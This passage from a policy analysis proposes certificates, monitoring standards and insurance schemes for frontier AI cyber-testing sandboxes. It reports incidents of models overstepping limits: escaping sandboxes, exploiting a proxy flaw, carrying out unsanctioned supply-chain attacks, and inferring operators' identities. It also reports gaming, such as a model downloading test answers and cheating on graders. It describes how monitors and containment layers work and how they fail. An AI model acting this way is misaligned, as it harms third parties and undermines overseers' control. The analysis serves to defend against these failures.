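The Australian guidance focuses more narrowly on higher-risk cyber tests, in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or testers have reduced its safeguards. But it defines a test harness more broadly, to include monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure. An inspector who used that definition would also examine the research platform around the sandbox.

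None of this yet requires an evaluator to get a certificate. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements, though best practice could later inform formal standards. Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would make frontier developers maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents. The announcement included no draft law and did not specify which companies or models it would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The US practices may affect lawsuits sooner. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably.

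### Six requirements for containment

The three documents overlap enough to suggest six requirements for a draft certificate. The evidence in the right-hand column is a proposal, because none of the agencies has written an inspection scheme.

| Requirement | Evidence an assessor would want |
|---|---|
| Verified isolation | A list of every outside connection with a reason for each, and the dated result of an attempt to reach outside systems from the test machines |
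| Limited permissions | A list of the accounts and credentials the model can use, proof that they expire quickly, and a demonstration that staff can cancel them |
| Live monitoring | The time from a staged violation to an alert, and proof that the model cannot alter the monitor or its logs |
| Tested shutdown | A timed drill in which staff stop one run and then all similar runs, and proof that runs stop if the monitor fails |
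| Retained logs | A past run, chosen by the assessor, that the evaluator can reconstruct from start to finish |
| Named authority | A signed decision that names the model and its permitted access, and a person on duty who can stop the test without asking anyone |

A connection test shows whether a route to the internet is open, but not whether a capable model could open one. The US agencies advise operators to expect that agents will often find misconfigurations. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before use, but using AI only where an escape could not harm critical systems. An assessor should ask for the results of these attacks.

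Isolation should also limit what the model can learn about its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A connection test would not reveal this kind of leak.

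Some evaluators argue that a fully offline test is too unrealistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, is among those suggesting that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments. Irregular sells such tests, but AISI had opened its own test for a similar reason. A certificate could distinguish offline sandboxes, which would have no route to any outside system, from connected ones, which would need separate approval for each model and a monitor that can block traffic before it leaves.

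A certificate could also end up confirming that procedures exist without testing whether they work. Irregular had a procedure for checking that a fictional company's name did not match a real company or website, but it missed a little-known domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. An assessor with a checklist would have found the procedure and approved it. It would be better to plant a real company's name in a practice test and see whether the system refuses to start. Evaluators can prepare for this kind of test too, but it is harder to pass with paperwork alone.

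The certificate should set a minimum period for keeping logs. TechRadar's Mitiga article gives 90 days as a typical period and lists three cases from 2026 that show why this is too short. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. Anthropic's January incident at Irregular went unnoticed for about seven months, so a year seems a sensible minimum.

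For authorisation, the US practices allow one risk assessment to cover several runs. This is reasonable, because Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations and nobody could sign a form for each one. But the assessment should name the model it covers. AISI would have had to reconsider its decision on internet access for a newer model if the signature had applied only to older ones.

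Live monitoring would probably cost a small evaluator more than the inspection. The NCSC has called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time staff, or about five with holidays. Five staff at $150,000 each would cost $750,000 a year. A small evaluator could instead run its riskiest tests only while staff are present, or have the monitor stop runs automatically, which is faster than relying on a person, and leave restarts to staff.

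### Tasks, graders and monitors

An evaluator could meet all six requirements and still publish a wrong score, because the security documents don't address test accuracy. The international guidance that AISI and its partner institutes completed in July covers more of what affects accuracy, including benchmark choice and scoring. A certificate that also covered the accuracy of measurements would need requirements for the tasks and the grader, as well as error rates for the monitor.

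The evaluator should write down what each task measures and have outside experts check a random sample of the tasks. The experts would confirm that each sampled task has a correct answer, that a model can reach it by permitted means, and that the model cannot look it up from inside the sandbox. The evaluator would publish the share of faulty tasks alongside the score.

The evaluator would show how the grader's marks compared with those of experts, both on a random sample and on transcripts with known cheating. The certificate could require the evaluator to publish its rule for counting runs in which the model cheated, along with the score under the alternative rules, but it could not settle which rule to use.

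Monitors are harder to assess because the events they look for are rare. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It adds that existing monitors also flag most of the hacking a model is supposed to do in a cyber test.

Suppose a fraction p of runs contain a real violation, and the monitor catches a fraction d of these and gives a false alarm in a fraction f of the other runs. The share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). If p is 1 in 10,000 and d is 90%, then on average 100,000 runs contain ten violations and the monitor catches nine.

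| False alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 47% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, staff would read more than 100 alarms for each real one and might start to ignore them. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent runs without a false alarm, by the rule of three. The evaluator would also have to stage violations late in long runs, because a monitor that works on short transcripts may fail on long ones.

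A certificate should state how often the monitor misses an attack, how often it raises a false alarm, and how many alarms the staff can review. Monitoring is easier in an offline sandbox, because any attempt to contact an outside address is suspicious, whatever the model is trying to do. In a connected sandbox, the monitor has to distinguish attacks from permitted traffic.

### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

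The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy offers a way to compare sandboxes by dividing each one into seven layers. It appeared in March 2026 and is still under community review. The chief executive of the software company Coder describes it in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*.

| Layer | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent's programs from the host machine? |
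| 2. Resource limits | Can the agent use up the memory, storage or time? |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | Which files can it read, change or delete? |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it communicate with? |
| 5. Credentials | Can it see or use passwords and keys? |
| 6. Action governance | Can it do something destructive or unauthorised? |
| 7. Observability | Can people see what it did, when and why? |

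Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the agent's program can ignore the limit.
- 2 means that software enforces the limit and the program cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could change the settings.
- 3 means that the operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies.
- 4 means that the sandbox does not contain the thing at all. For example, it has no network device.

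A separate score from 0 to 3 rates how finely the operator can adjust each layer. The taxonomy also sets thresholds for particular threats. A sandbox needs at least 2 on layers 3, 4 and 5 to count as protected against data theft.

Suppose a sandbox's layers score 4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The sandbox fails the test for data theft because its network layer scores 1, even though its average of 2.7 looks respectable. A certificate should therefore give the score for every layer and never an average.

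A threshold of 2 is probably too low for frontier cyber tests. The Coder executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public information and gave its network boundary about 2. The only permitted exit was a proxy, and the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. The environment would have met the threshold on that layer, but it still failed. An offline sandbox for a model that can find unknown flaws should score 4 on the network layer.

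When an evaluator uses two products together, the taxonomy gives the combination the higher of their two scores on each layer. This is correct if everything has to pass through the stronger barrier, but if the agent can go around that barrier, the lower score is the right one.

The project has scored 26 products, but almost all of the scores are based on documentation, not hands-on tests. Irregular's documents might have earned a good network score even while the connection was open. The project also provides a program that tests a running sandbox, and an assessor should rely on its results rather than the documentation-based scores. TechRadar's Coder article identifies two further gaps: no layer deals with what happens after an escape, and the observability score doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. The draft certificate's monitoring and shutdown requirements would cover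 both.

### A record of every run

Scores describe a sandbox on the day of the inspection. If someone finds a fault months later, the evaluator has to work out which tests it affected. A commentary in SC Media proposes keeping a record of each run's configuration, which it compares to a receipt. The record would list the date, harness version, network policy, targets and safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and where the evidence is stored.

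Suppose an evaluator has done 40,000 runs for six customers and discovers that one network setting was wrong from 3 March to 20 April. With these records, it can search for that setting and find the affected runs, for example 6,200 runs for three customers.

SC Media's commentary proposes giving customers a contractual right to request this search. An evaluator that warned customers of a defect would also have to report which control had failed and whether any traffic had left the test environment. Limiting these warnings to serious defects would keep customers from being overwhelmed by notices about minor bugs.

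The record is especially necessary because repeating a test may not reproduce an incident. Participants at a NIST workshop in May pointed out that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to examine how its guidance on logs should change for AI, including for forensic evidence.

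An evaluator's records may be incomplete, or an agent may have tampered with them. A victim's logs offer an independent check. Hugging Face, for example, recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion into its systems. TechRadar's Mitiga article criticises the US practices for omitting accounts and access tokens from the layers to monitor, although agents often act through them. A certificate could require the evaluator to log every use of an account or token, so that investigators can match the evaluator's records with the victim's.

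### What sandbox evidence can support

*AI Sandboxes*, by three researchers at Fujitsu, describes a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). Many of its examples are robots and industrial machines, but a test of whether a model can break into a network has the same parts.

| Symbol | Part | Example in a network test |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The model and its tools |
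| E | Environment | The imitation company network |
| B | Boundary | The barrier around that network |
| C | Conditions the tester can vary | The access the model starts with |
| M | Measurement | Monitors and the grader |
| I | Intervention | The shutdown mechanism |
| A | Preserved evidence | Logs and the record of each run |
| R | Remaining risk | Attacks that nobody tried |

The six containment requirements mostly cover B, M, I and A. Whether a score carries over to a real company depends heavily on how closely E resembles one, and nobody can learn that by inspecting the boundary. Under the paper's weakest-link rule, a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs, so excellent isolation cannot make up for an unrealistic network. A missing record can also invalidate a result. In the paper's robot example, a complete record of the forces on a gripper cannot support a safety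 claim if the calibration file is missing.

A certificate should state what was tested and what risks remain, because people might take a general claim such as "This sandbox is secure" to mean more than it does. For example, it could state that on 3 March an assessor found no outside connection from a named configuration, and that a named model tried to break out for 48 hours and failed. Some readers would still shorten this to "certified safe", so the certifier could forbid developers to cite the certificate in claims about a model's safety.

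### Would it have caught the failures of 2026?

| Failure | Would the draft certificate have caught it? | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Open connection at Irregular | Probably, before the test | Connection test compared with the agreed setup |
| Fictional name that matched a real domain | Probably, if the check was automatic | Name lookup before each run |
| Unknown flaw at OpenAI | Probably not in advance, but it might have limited the damage | Live monitoring and automatic shutdown |
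| Internet access that AISI granted | Not through an isolation test, but probably through renewed approval | Signed decision for each model |
| Kimi K3's download of the answers | Not through containment checks alone | Search for the answers from inside the sandbox |
| Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Probably many of them | Expert review of a random sample |
| METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol | No, though readers would see the reason for the difference | Published rule for cheating |

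Irregular calls the internet access unintentional, but it also says that controlled access is sometimes critical for realistic tests. If the recorded configuration had allowed access, a connection test would have matched it and the assessor would have passed the environment. To find the mistake, someone would have had to compare the result with Anthropic's prompt, which told the model that it was offline. The developer and the evaluator should therefore sign the same description of the setup. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on the setup with its customers.

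A name lookup would also have missed one of Irregular's cases, in which a model went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials. Only a closed connection or a monitor would have stopped that.

AISI's sandbox could have passed the isolation test, because the misconduct did not require any agent to break out of it. A certificate that covered only isolation would therefore have been falsely reassuring. Live monitoring would probably have ended the misconduct sooner.

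At OpenAI, the best opportunity to stop the attack came after it had begun, because the agents worked on it for days and a monitor with the power to stop them would have had many chances.

These results make the draft certificate look better than it is, because its requirements draw on guidance that the agencies wrote after the incidents. The next failure may involve something that none of the checks covers.

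### When the certificate should lapse

Certain events should suspend all or part of the certificate before its term ends.

| Event | What the evaluator stops | What restores approval |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Connected tests of that model | Offline tests, then a new signed decision |
| Wider network access | Every run on that configuration | A new connection test and the assessor's review |
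| A newly found flaw in a component | Runs that depend on the component | A repair and a repeat of the attack |
| A containment failure or serious near-miss | Runs on that configuration and similar ones | Proof that the new controls would have caught it |
| A broken monitor or missing logs | Affected runs, immediately | A successful test of the monitor and logs |
| Twelve months without any of these | Runs after the expiry date | A full inspection |

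A new model should start offline because nobody yet knows whether the connected sandbox can contain it. Before connecting it, the evaluator could measure how well it breaks out of containers, for example with AISI's SandboxEscapeBench. If the model scored higher than the strongest model the assessor had approved for the connected sandbox, it would stay offline until a new review.

A model's behavior, as well as its skill, can be a reason for a review. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An evaluator should therefore not treat a new model from a familiar developer as a minor update.

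The US agencies recommend rebuilding from verified copies of the software after an incident and checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown work. They also suggest replaying the agent's actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them. This would be a good condition for restoring a certificate, and it produces evidence an assessor can examine.

An evaluator should be able to install a repair at once, repeat the automatic checks and send the results to the assessor afterwards. If repairs had to wait for an assessor's visit, the evaluator would have the same reason as OpenSSL's developers to leave a fault in place.

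Ordinary changes also need quick approval. An evaluator with 48 to 72 hours for a pre-release test cannot wait a week, because the developer might release the model without the results. Software could handle most re-approvals with the same automatic checks. The assessor would be needed only when the evaluator wanted wider access or had had a serious failure.

The cost would still be hardest on small evaluators. A $60,000 inspection would take 6% of the annual income of an evaluator that earns $1 million, but only 0.12% for one that earns $50 million. A certifier could exempt low-risk tests, such as those in which a model only answers questions. It could also approve a standard configuration once and let each evaluator show that its own installation matches. If approving the configuration cost $200,000 and ten evaluators shared it, each would pay $20,000 plus perhaps $10,000 for a local check,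 half the price of a separate inspection. But any flaw the assessor missed would affect all ten, and they might all have to stop testing at once if someone found it.

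## What insurance could cover frontier AI testing?

Even a certified test environment can fail, and somebody has to pay for the damage. The money could come from a commercial policy that requires a certificate, a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, or a government backstop, which is a promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. The law could also require anyone who runs a dangerous test to carry insurance.

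| | Commercial policy with a certificate | Mutual insurer | Federal backstop | Compulsory cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The insurer, out of premiums | All members, through premiums and extra charges after an accident | Companies first, then taxpayers | The insurer of whoever ran the test |
| Who sets safety conditions | The insurer and the standard's author | The mutual's board and inspectors | Insurers, plus any conditions Congress adds | The law sets a minimum and insurers add to it |
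| Losses covered | Those the policy names, up to about $50 million | Large losses that members agree to share | Catastrophes that fit a legal definition | Damage to outsiders |
| Above the limit | The policyholder pays until its money runs out | The member at fault pays until its money runs out | Congress decides | The test's operator pays until its money runs out |

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for rare, extreme losses.

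### Commercial cover tied to a certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, already links insurance to a certificate, but its insurance is for AI agents that businesses deploy, not for tests. Its customers must meet AIUC-1, a standard it launched in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An outside auditor collects evidence and writes a report every year, while AIUC does the technical testing itself every quarter. Its policies cover up to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS.

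An insurer of test environments could copy AIUC-1's quarterly retests, because a sandbox may change a lot between annual audits. The controls would need rewriting, because they are meant to stop a finished product from misbehaving, whereas an evaluator may switch off a model's safeguards on purpose. AIUC-1 also lets the vendor decide what counts as an agent and which agent to certify. An evaluator with the same freedom could certify its most secure sandbox and run its riskiest tests in another.

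The main criticism of AIUC-1 is that one company has too many roles. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. An easier standard would let AIUC sell more certificates and policies. By contrast, an outside body accredits the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

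AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. How strong that reason is depends on AIUC's share of each loss. Co-founder Rune Kvist has said that big insurers' balance sheets would back the policies, according to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises 15M to insure AI agents*. If AIUC bore 10% of a $20 million claim, it would lose $2 million. If it bore none and earned a commission on each sale, the claim would mainly hurt its reputation and its relationship with the insurers, though the insurers would still have a reason to check its work.

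Separating the certifier from the insurer would remove one conflict of interest but might make inspections less careful, because a certifier that pays no claims has less to lose from doing them badly, as the PIP case showed. A reasonable compromise would be for the insurer to choose and pay an independent inspector, so that neither the evaluator nor the seller of the certificate controls the result.

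An evaluator would also have to check how its policy describes the model. CSIS reports that after the Hugging Face breach, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. A policy for testing should expressly cover actions by the model under test, including those the evaluator did not authorise.

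Measurement failures would need different policy wording, and Munich Re's aiSure policy is a possible template. The insurer and customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. A similar policy for a grader could pay for rescoring if an expert review found that the grader missed more than 1% of dangerous transcripts. This would cover the evaluator's own costs, but not the harm from a model already released because of the wrong score.

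For small accidents, commercial insurance is the most practical of the four arrangements, but larger policies are hard to find. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

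### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC, which could gain from a larger market for AI insurance, and Trout is a research fellow there.

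In January, Trout had described how such a mutual might work. It would be a non-profit, and each member's premium would depend on how risky its practices were and how much AI work it did. No member could control the board alone, which would make the mutual more independent than a captive. US law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, so competitors could cooperate this way, but the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit an AI company.

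Mutuals handle some large and unusual risks. Shipowners have insured one another through mutual clubs since the nineteenth century, and these clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual, is closer in size to what frontier AI would need, because it also has few members, each exposed to large losses.

In a hypothetical example, six developers form a mutual and each agrees to pay up to $2 billion after an event. They split every loss equally, and the mutual has no other money.

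| Loss | Member at fault pays | Other five pay in total | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $167 million | $833 million | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | $88 billion |

After the mutual paid $12 billion of the $100 billion loss, the member at fault would owe the remaining $88 billion. If it could raise $30 billion before going bankrupt, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $58 billion. The mutual would also have less than $12 billion if a member could not pay its share. This is a real risk because a disaster at one AI company could reduce the value of all of them just when their payments were due.

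Equal sharing also weakens each member's reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by three percentage points. It prevents $30 million of expected damage a year but saves the member that buys it only $5 million, because the other five would have paid most of the loss. If the member at fault had to pay the first $500 million alone, its share of a $1 billion loss would rise to about $583 million. The safeguard would then save it $17.5 million a year and be worth buying. The mutual could also require the safeguard, since its members together would save the full $30 million.

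The contract would have to define an event carefully. A flaw in a shared test harness might cause separate $5 billion accidents at four members. The mutual would pay $12 billion of the $20 billion if the accidents counted as one event, but the full amount if they counted as four, in which case each member would owe about $3.3 billion.

The mutual's members could raise more money by selling catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes for frontier AI. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Unlike the members' own contributions, the bonds would bring in money from outside the AI industry, but investors might demand a very high return for a risk that nobody can estimate well.

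Developers may have little reason to join a scheme that makes them pay for a rival's mistakes. A proposal on Lawfare would change this by making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. Each company would then be exposed to its rivals' accidents whether or not it joined the scheme, so it would have a reason to monitor them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that companies in this position might set up mutuals voluntarily, as many of the largest US law firms have done even though they compete and could buy commercial cover.

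If developers did not cooperate, Trout would have the government require catastrophe cover and make insurers offer it through a joint company. He expects that premiums would then be higher and the developers' relationship with the insurer more hostile.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would not automatically cover third-party evaluators, because they would not be members. It could cover them when they test a member's model, but if evaluators needed this cover to operate, the companies they assess would have power over them. The mutual might withdraw cover after an embarrassing report and cite a technical reason for doing so. Evaluators would therefore need seats on the mutual's board, or a right to appeal to someone the developers do not control.

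### A federal backstop

In a CSIS paper funded by Fathom, Gregory Allen recommends that Congress prepare a backstop with layers like those in the Price-Anderson Act. He cites a July 2026 report by AIUC, insurers, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND. That report suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and finally federal money. If the pool held $20 billion, a $100 billion accident would leave the government or the victims to bear $79.5 billion.

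Allen prefers this design to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the US government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. The July report warns that this law works as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has made companies less careful. With an industry pool below the federal layer, developers would lose a lot of their own money before taxpayers paid anything.

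A backstop also needs a clear trigger. Allen wants the law to define the kind of model failure that qualifies, the total loss needed, and the official who decides whether an event meets the definition. He cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The $1.4 billion dispute ended in a settlement in January 2024.

A law written for failures of widely used models might not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a sandbox, so Congress would have to include accidents during training and testing in the definition. It would also have to decide whether an evaluator could use the industry pool without having paid into it.

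Allen points out that the nuclear model fits deployed AI poorly, because reactors are few and easy to locate, while thousands of businesses use the same AI model. Frontier testing is closer to the nuclear case, because a few known organisations run the most dangerous tests and an investigator can often trace an accident to one of them. A backstop limited to testing would therefore be easier to define than one for all AI losses.

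Allen also argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe ever triggered it. The government would then make no payments, but it would still have given the industry valuable protection from the first day. If the government faced a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of paying $50 billion, that protection would be worth about $50 million a year, and the government could charge for it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers pay fees that reflect their risk.

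Under that proposal, the government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. Developers would have a reason to claim that the risk is low, so the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. Those assumptions may not hold if a few developers agree on their answers beforehand.

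A backstop would have made little difference in 2026, because none of the known containment failures came close to causing $500 million in damage. Allen would phase in the plan, starting with collecting data on incidents, so that Congress knows what it is promising. Congress may be slow to act anyway. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes competing federal AI proposals as unlikely to advance soon and liability for frontier AI as unresolved.

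### Compulsory cover for risky tests

The case for compulsory cover is that a right to compensation is worth little if whoever caused the damage cannot pay. In the EU's regulatory sandboxes for supervised AI testing, for example, participants remain liable under Article 57 of the EU AI Act for damage their experiments cause to third parties, but the article does not require them to carry insurance. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that start-ups and other small companies get priority access, and these are the participants least able to pay a large claim.

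Unlike frontier cyber tests, these programmes mainly help companies prepare high-risk products, such as hiring software, for sale. Participation is also voluntary, and Ahern worries that companies may already find it unattractive. A compulsory premium could drive some of them to test without supervision. A rule that applied to the dangerous test wherever it took place would avoid this.

The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 offers a model for paying victims. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find out whether the software, a sensor or the owner was to blame.

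A similar law for AI testing would have suited the Irregular cases. If an escaped model had damaged a company's database, the company could have claimed from the insurer of whoever ran the test. The insurer, Irregular and Anthropic could then have argued about the network settings and the prompt without delaying the payment. The law could also make the insurer pay even if the evaluator had broken a policy condition, for example by switching off a monitor, and then let the insurer recover the money from the evaluator.

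AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares compulsory cover for AI developers with car insurance, which nearly every US state requires. Because car insurers pay for accidents, they fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The comparison supports compulsory insurance in general, but an insurer of AI tests could not learn from millions of accidents or spread its losses over millions of policyholders, as car insurers can.

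A compulsory policy is also useless if nobody sells it or evaluators cannot afford it. If an evaluator needed $50 million of cover and the insurer put the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, the annual premium would be at least $500,000. An evaluator with an annual income of $3 million would spend at least a sixth of it on insurance.

It would make more sense to require the developer, rather than the evaluator, to buy the policy for tests of its own models and to name the evaluator as an insured party. The developer can better afford the premium, and it benefits from the test. The requirement could apply only to tests in which a model has reduced safeguards and can run code or use a network, since a model that only answers questions during a test cannot damage a third party's server.

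### Liability between developers and small evaluators

Most third-party evaluators are small non-profits, and it is unclear who will fund the larger role that developers and the White House now want them to have, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Many could not survive one large claim. A government institute such as AISI is backed by the state, but a private evaluator needs someone else to take on most of the risk.

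A contract can protect an evaluator from large losses through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. In an invented example, a model escapes during an outside test and does $30 million of damage. The evaluator pays the first $500,000, its insurer pays the next $4.5 million, and the developer, which has promised to cover everything above that, pays the remaining $25 million. The evaluator still has a reason to be careful, but the accident does not bankrupt it.

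The contract would need terms for losses that are the evaluator's fault. A developer would reasonably refuse to pay for an evaluator that had deliberately ignored the agreed network settings. But if ordinary carelessness cancelled the developer's promise to pay, the evaluator would lose its protection when it was most likely to need it. A signed description of the setup, which a certificate could require, would help settle who was at fault. If the description listed the sandbox as offline and the evaluator had left it connected, the evaluator would pay its $500,000 and perhaps a higher premium the next year. If the developer had asked for internet access, the developer could pay the whole loss.

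An indemnity also does not stop a victim from suing the evaluator, and it is worthless if the developer goes bankrupt. It could make the evaluator less independent, because an evaluator that relies on the developer for protection may hesitate to publish a damaging report. The indemnity should therefore apply whatever the evaluator finds and continue after the contract ends. Compulsory insurance would be safer than an indemnity alone, since the money would come from a separate company.

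Liability for wrong scores needs a separate rule. Evaluators that could never be liable would have less reason to check their graders, but few small evaluators would dare to publish a reassuring result if people harmed by a released model could sue the evaluator that had tested it. One solution would be to limit an evaluator's liability for honest mistakes to the amount of its insurance, with no limit for fraud or for hiding a known fault. The developer would remain responsible for its decision to release the model.

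### Can monitoring replace a history of losses?

Some insurers and monitoring companies hope to price AI risk by watching systems continuously. A Mondaq article describes continuous monitoring as a possible substitute for the missing loss history. An insurer would receive records of errors, changes in behaviour, human interventions and software updates, instead of relying on one inspection a year. The article quotes the head of Raids AI, a company that sells such monitoring, on why it is critical.

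For a test environment, the expected yearly loss depends on how often models try to escape, how often they succeed, and how much damage each escape does. Monitoring measures attempts fairly well, but if it records 40 attempts in a year, the insurer still needs the success rate and the damage per escape to estimate the loss.

| Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Average damage per escape | Expected yearly loss |
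|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 100 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 10 | $5 million | $20 million |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 100 even though the monitor recorded the same thing. The evaluator can narrow the range for successful escapes by staging attacks against its own sandbox. Trout points out that such tests are fairly cheap for AI, whereas nobody could stress-test a nuclear reactor in the same way. The tests are of little help in estimating the cost of an escape, which depends on whose systems the model reaches and what it does there.

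Insurers can estimate the cost of an accident during testing from hypothetical scenarios. US insurers already have to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For testing, the scenarios might include a model that publishes malicious code in popular software, or one that shuts down a hospital's network. Several insurers could price each scenario separately. Even a range as wide as $10 million to $10 billion would show them how uncertain their estimates are.

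LawAI's broader concern is that victims and insurers may never learn what part AI played in an incident. This is a serious problem for ordinary cyberattacks but a smaller one for testing, because a good evaluator records everything the model does. Shared records would make monitoring more useful. AIUC has advised the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system, on what such records should contain. AIUC's list includes the source of the failure, how long detection took, and which control prevented or limited the loss.

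Monitoring may also cause disputes between insurers and customers. Mondaq warns of arguments over gaps in the logs, slow responses to alerts, or problems already visible in the data. An evaluator might respond by recording less. The insurer could discourage this in the policy by charging a higher premium when logs are missing and promising not to refuse a claim merely because an honest log showed a mistake.

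Monitoring can therefore only partly replace loss history. It can help an insurer decide whether to renew a policy, charge less, or suspend cover when a control stops working, but not how high to set the policy's limit. With no record of large losses, the insurer would be wise to start with a low limit and raise it as evidence from near-misses and staged attacks accumulates.

### Losses that money cannot repair

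Insurance works best for damage with a price, such as broken servers, lost working time, investigations and legal fees. It can pay compensation for other harms but cannot reverse them. If a model publishes someone's private data, a payment cannot make the data secret again, and if a model copies its own weights to outside computers, nobody can be sure of finding and deleting every copy. It may also be necessary to pay the family of someone who dies after an attack on a hospital.

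Some losses are also too large for any of these arrangements. Lawfare cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The hypothetical mutual's $12 billion would cover less than 0.1% of that. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, so only regulation beforehand works against a catastrophe.

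Insurance can help prevent catastrophes even though it can't fully compensate for them. An insurer with $500 million at stake would have a strong reason to demand an offline sandbox, and the same sandbox would help prevent a loss of $500 billion. But the insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so it may agree to a test that is worth the risk to the insurer but not to the public. Someone who answers to the public therefore needs the power to refuse permission for such tests, even when the evaluator is certified and fully insured.

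## Who would write the standards and check the evaluators?

In most places, nobody outside an AI company can yet refuse permission for a dangerous AI test. The company also chooses who evaluates its model, usually pays for the work and controls access to the model, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose the next contract.

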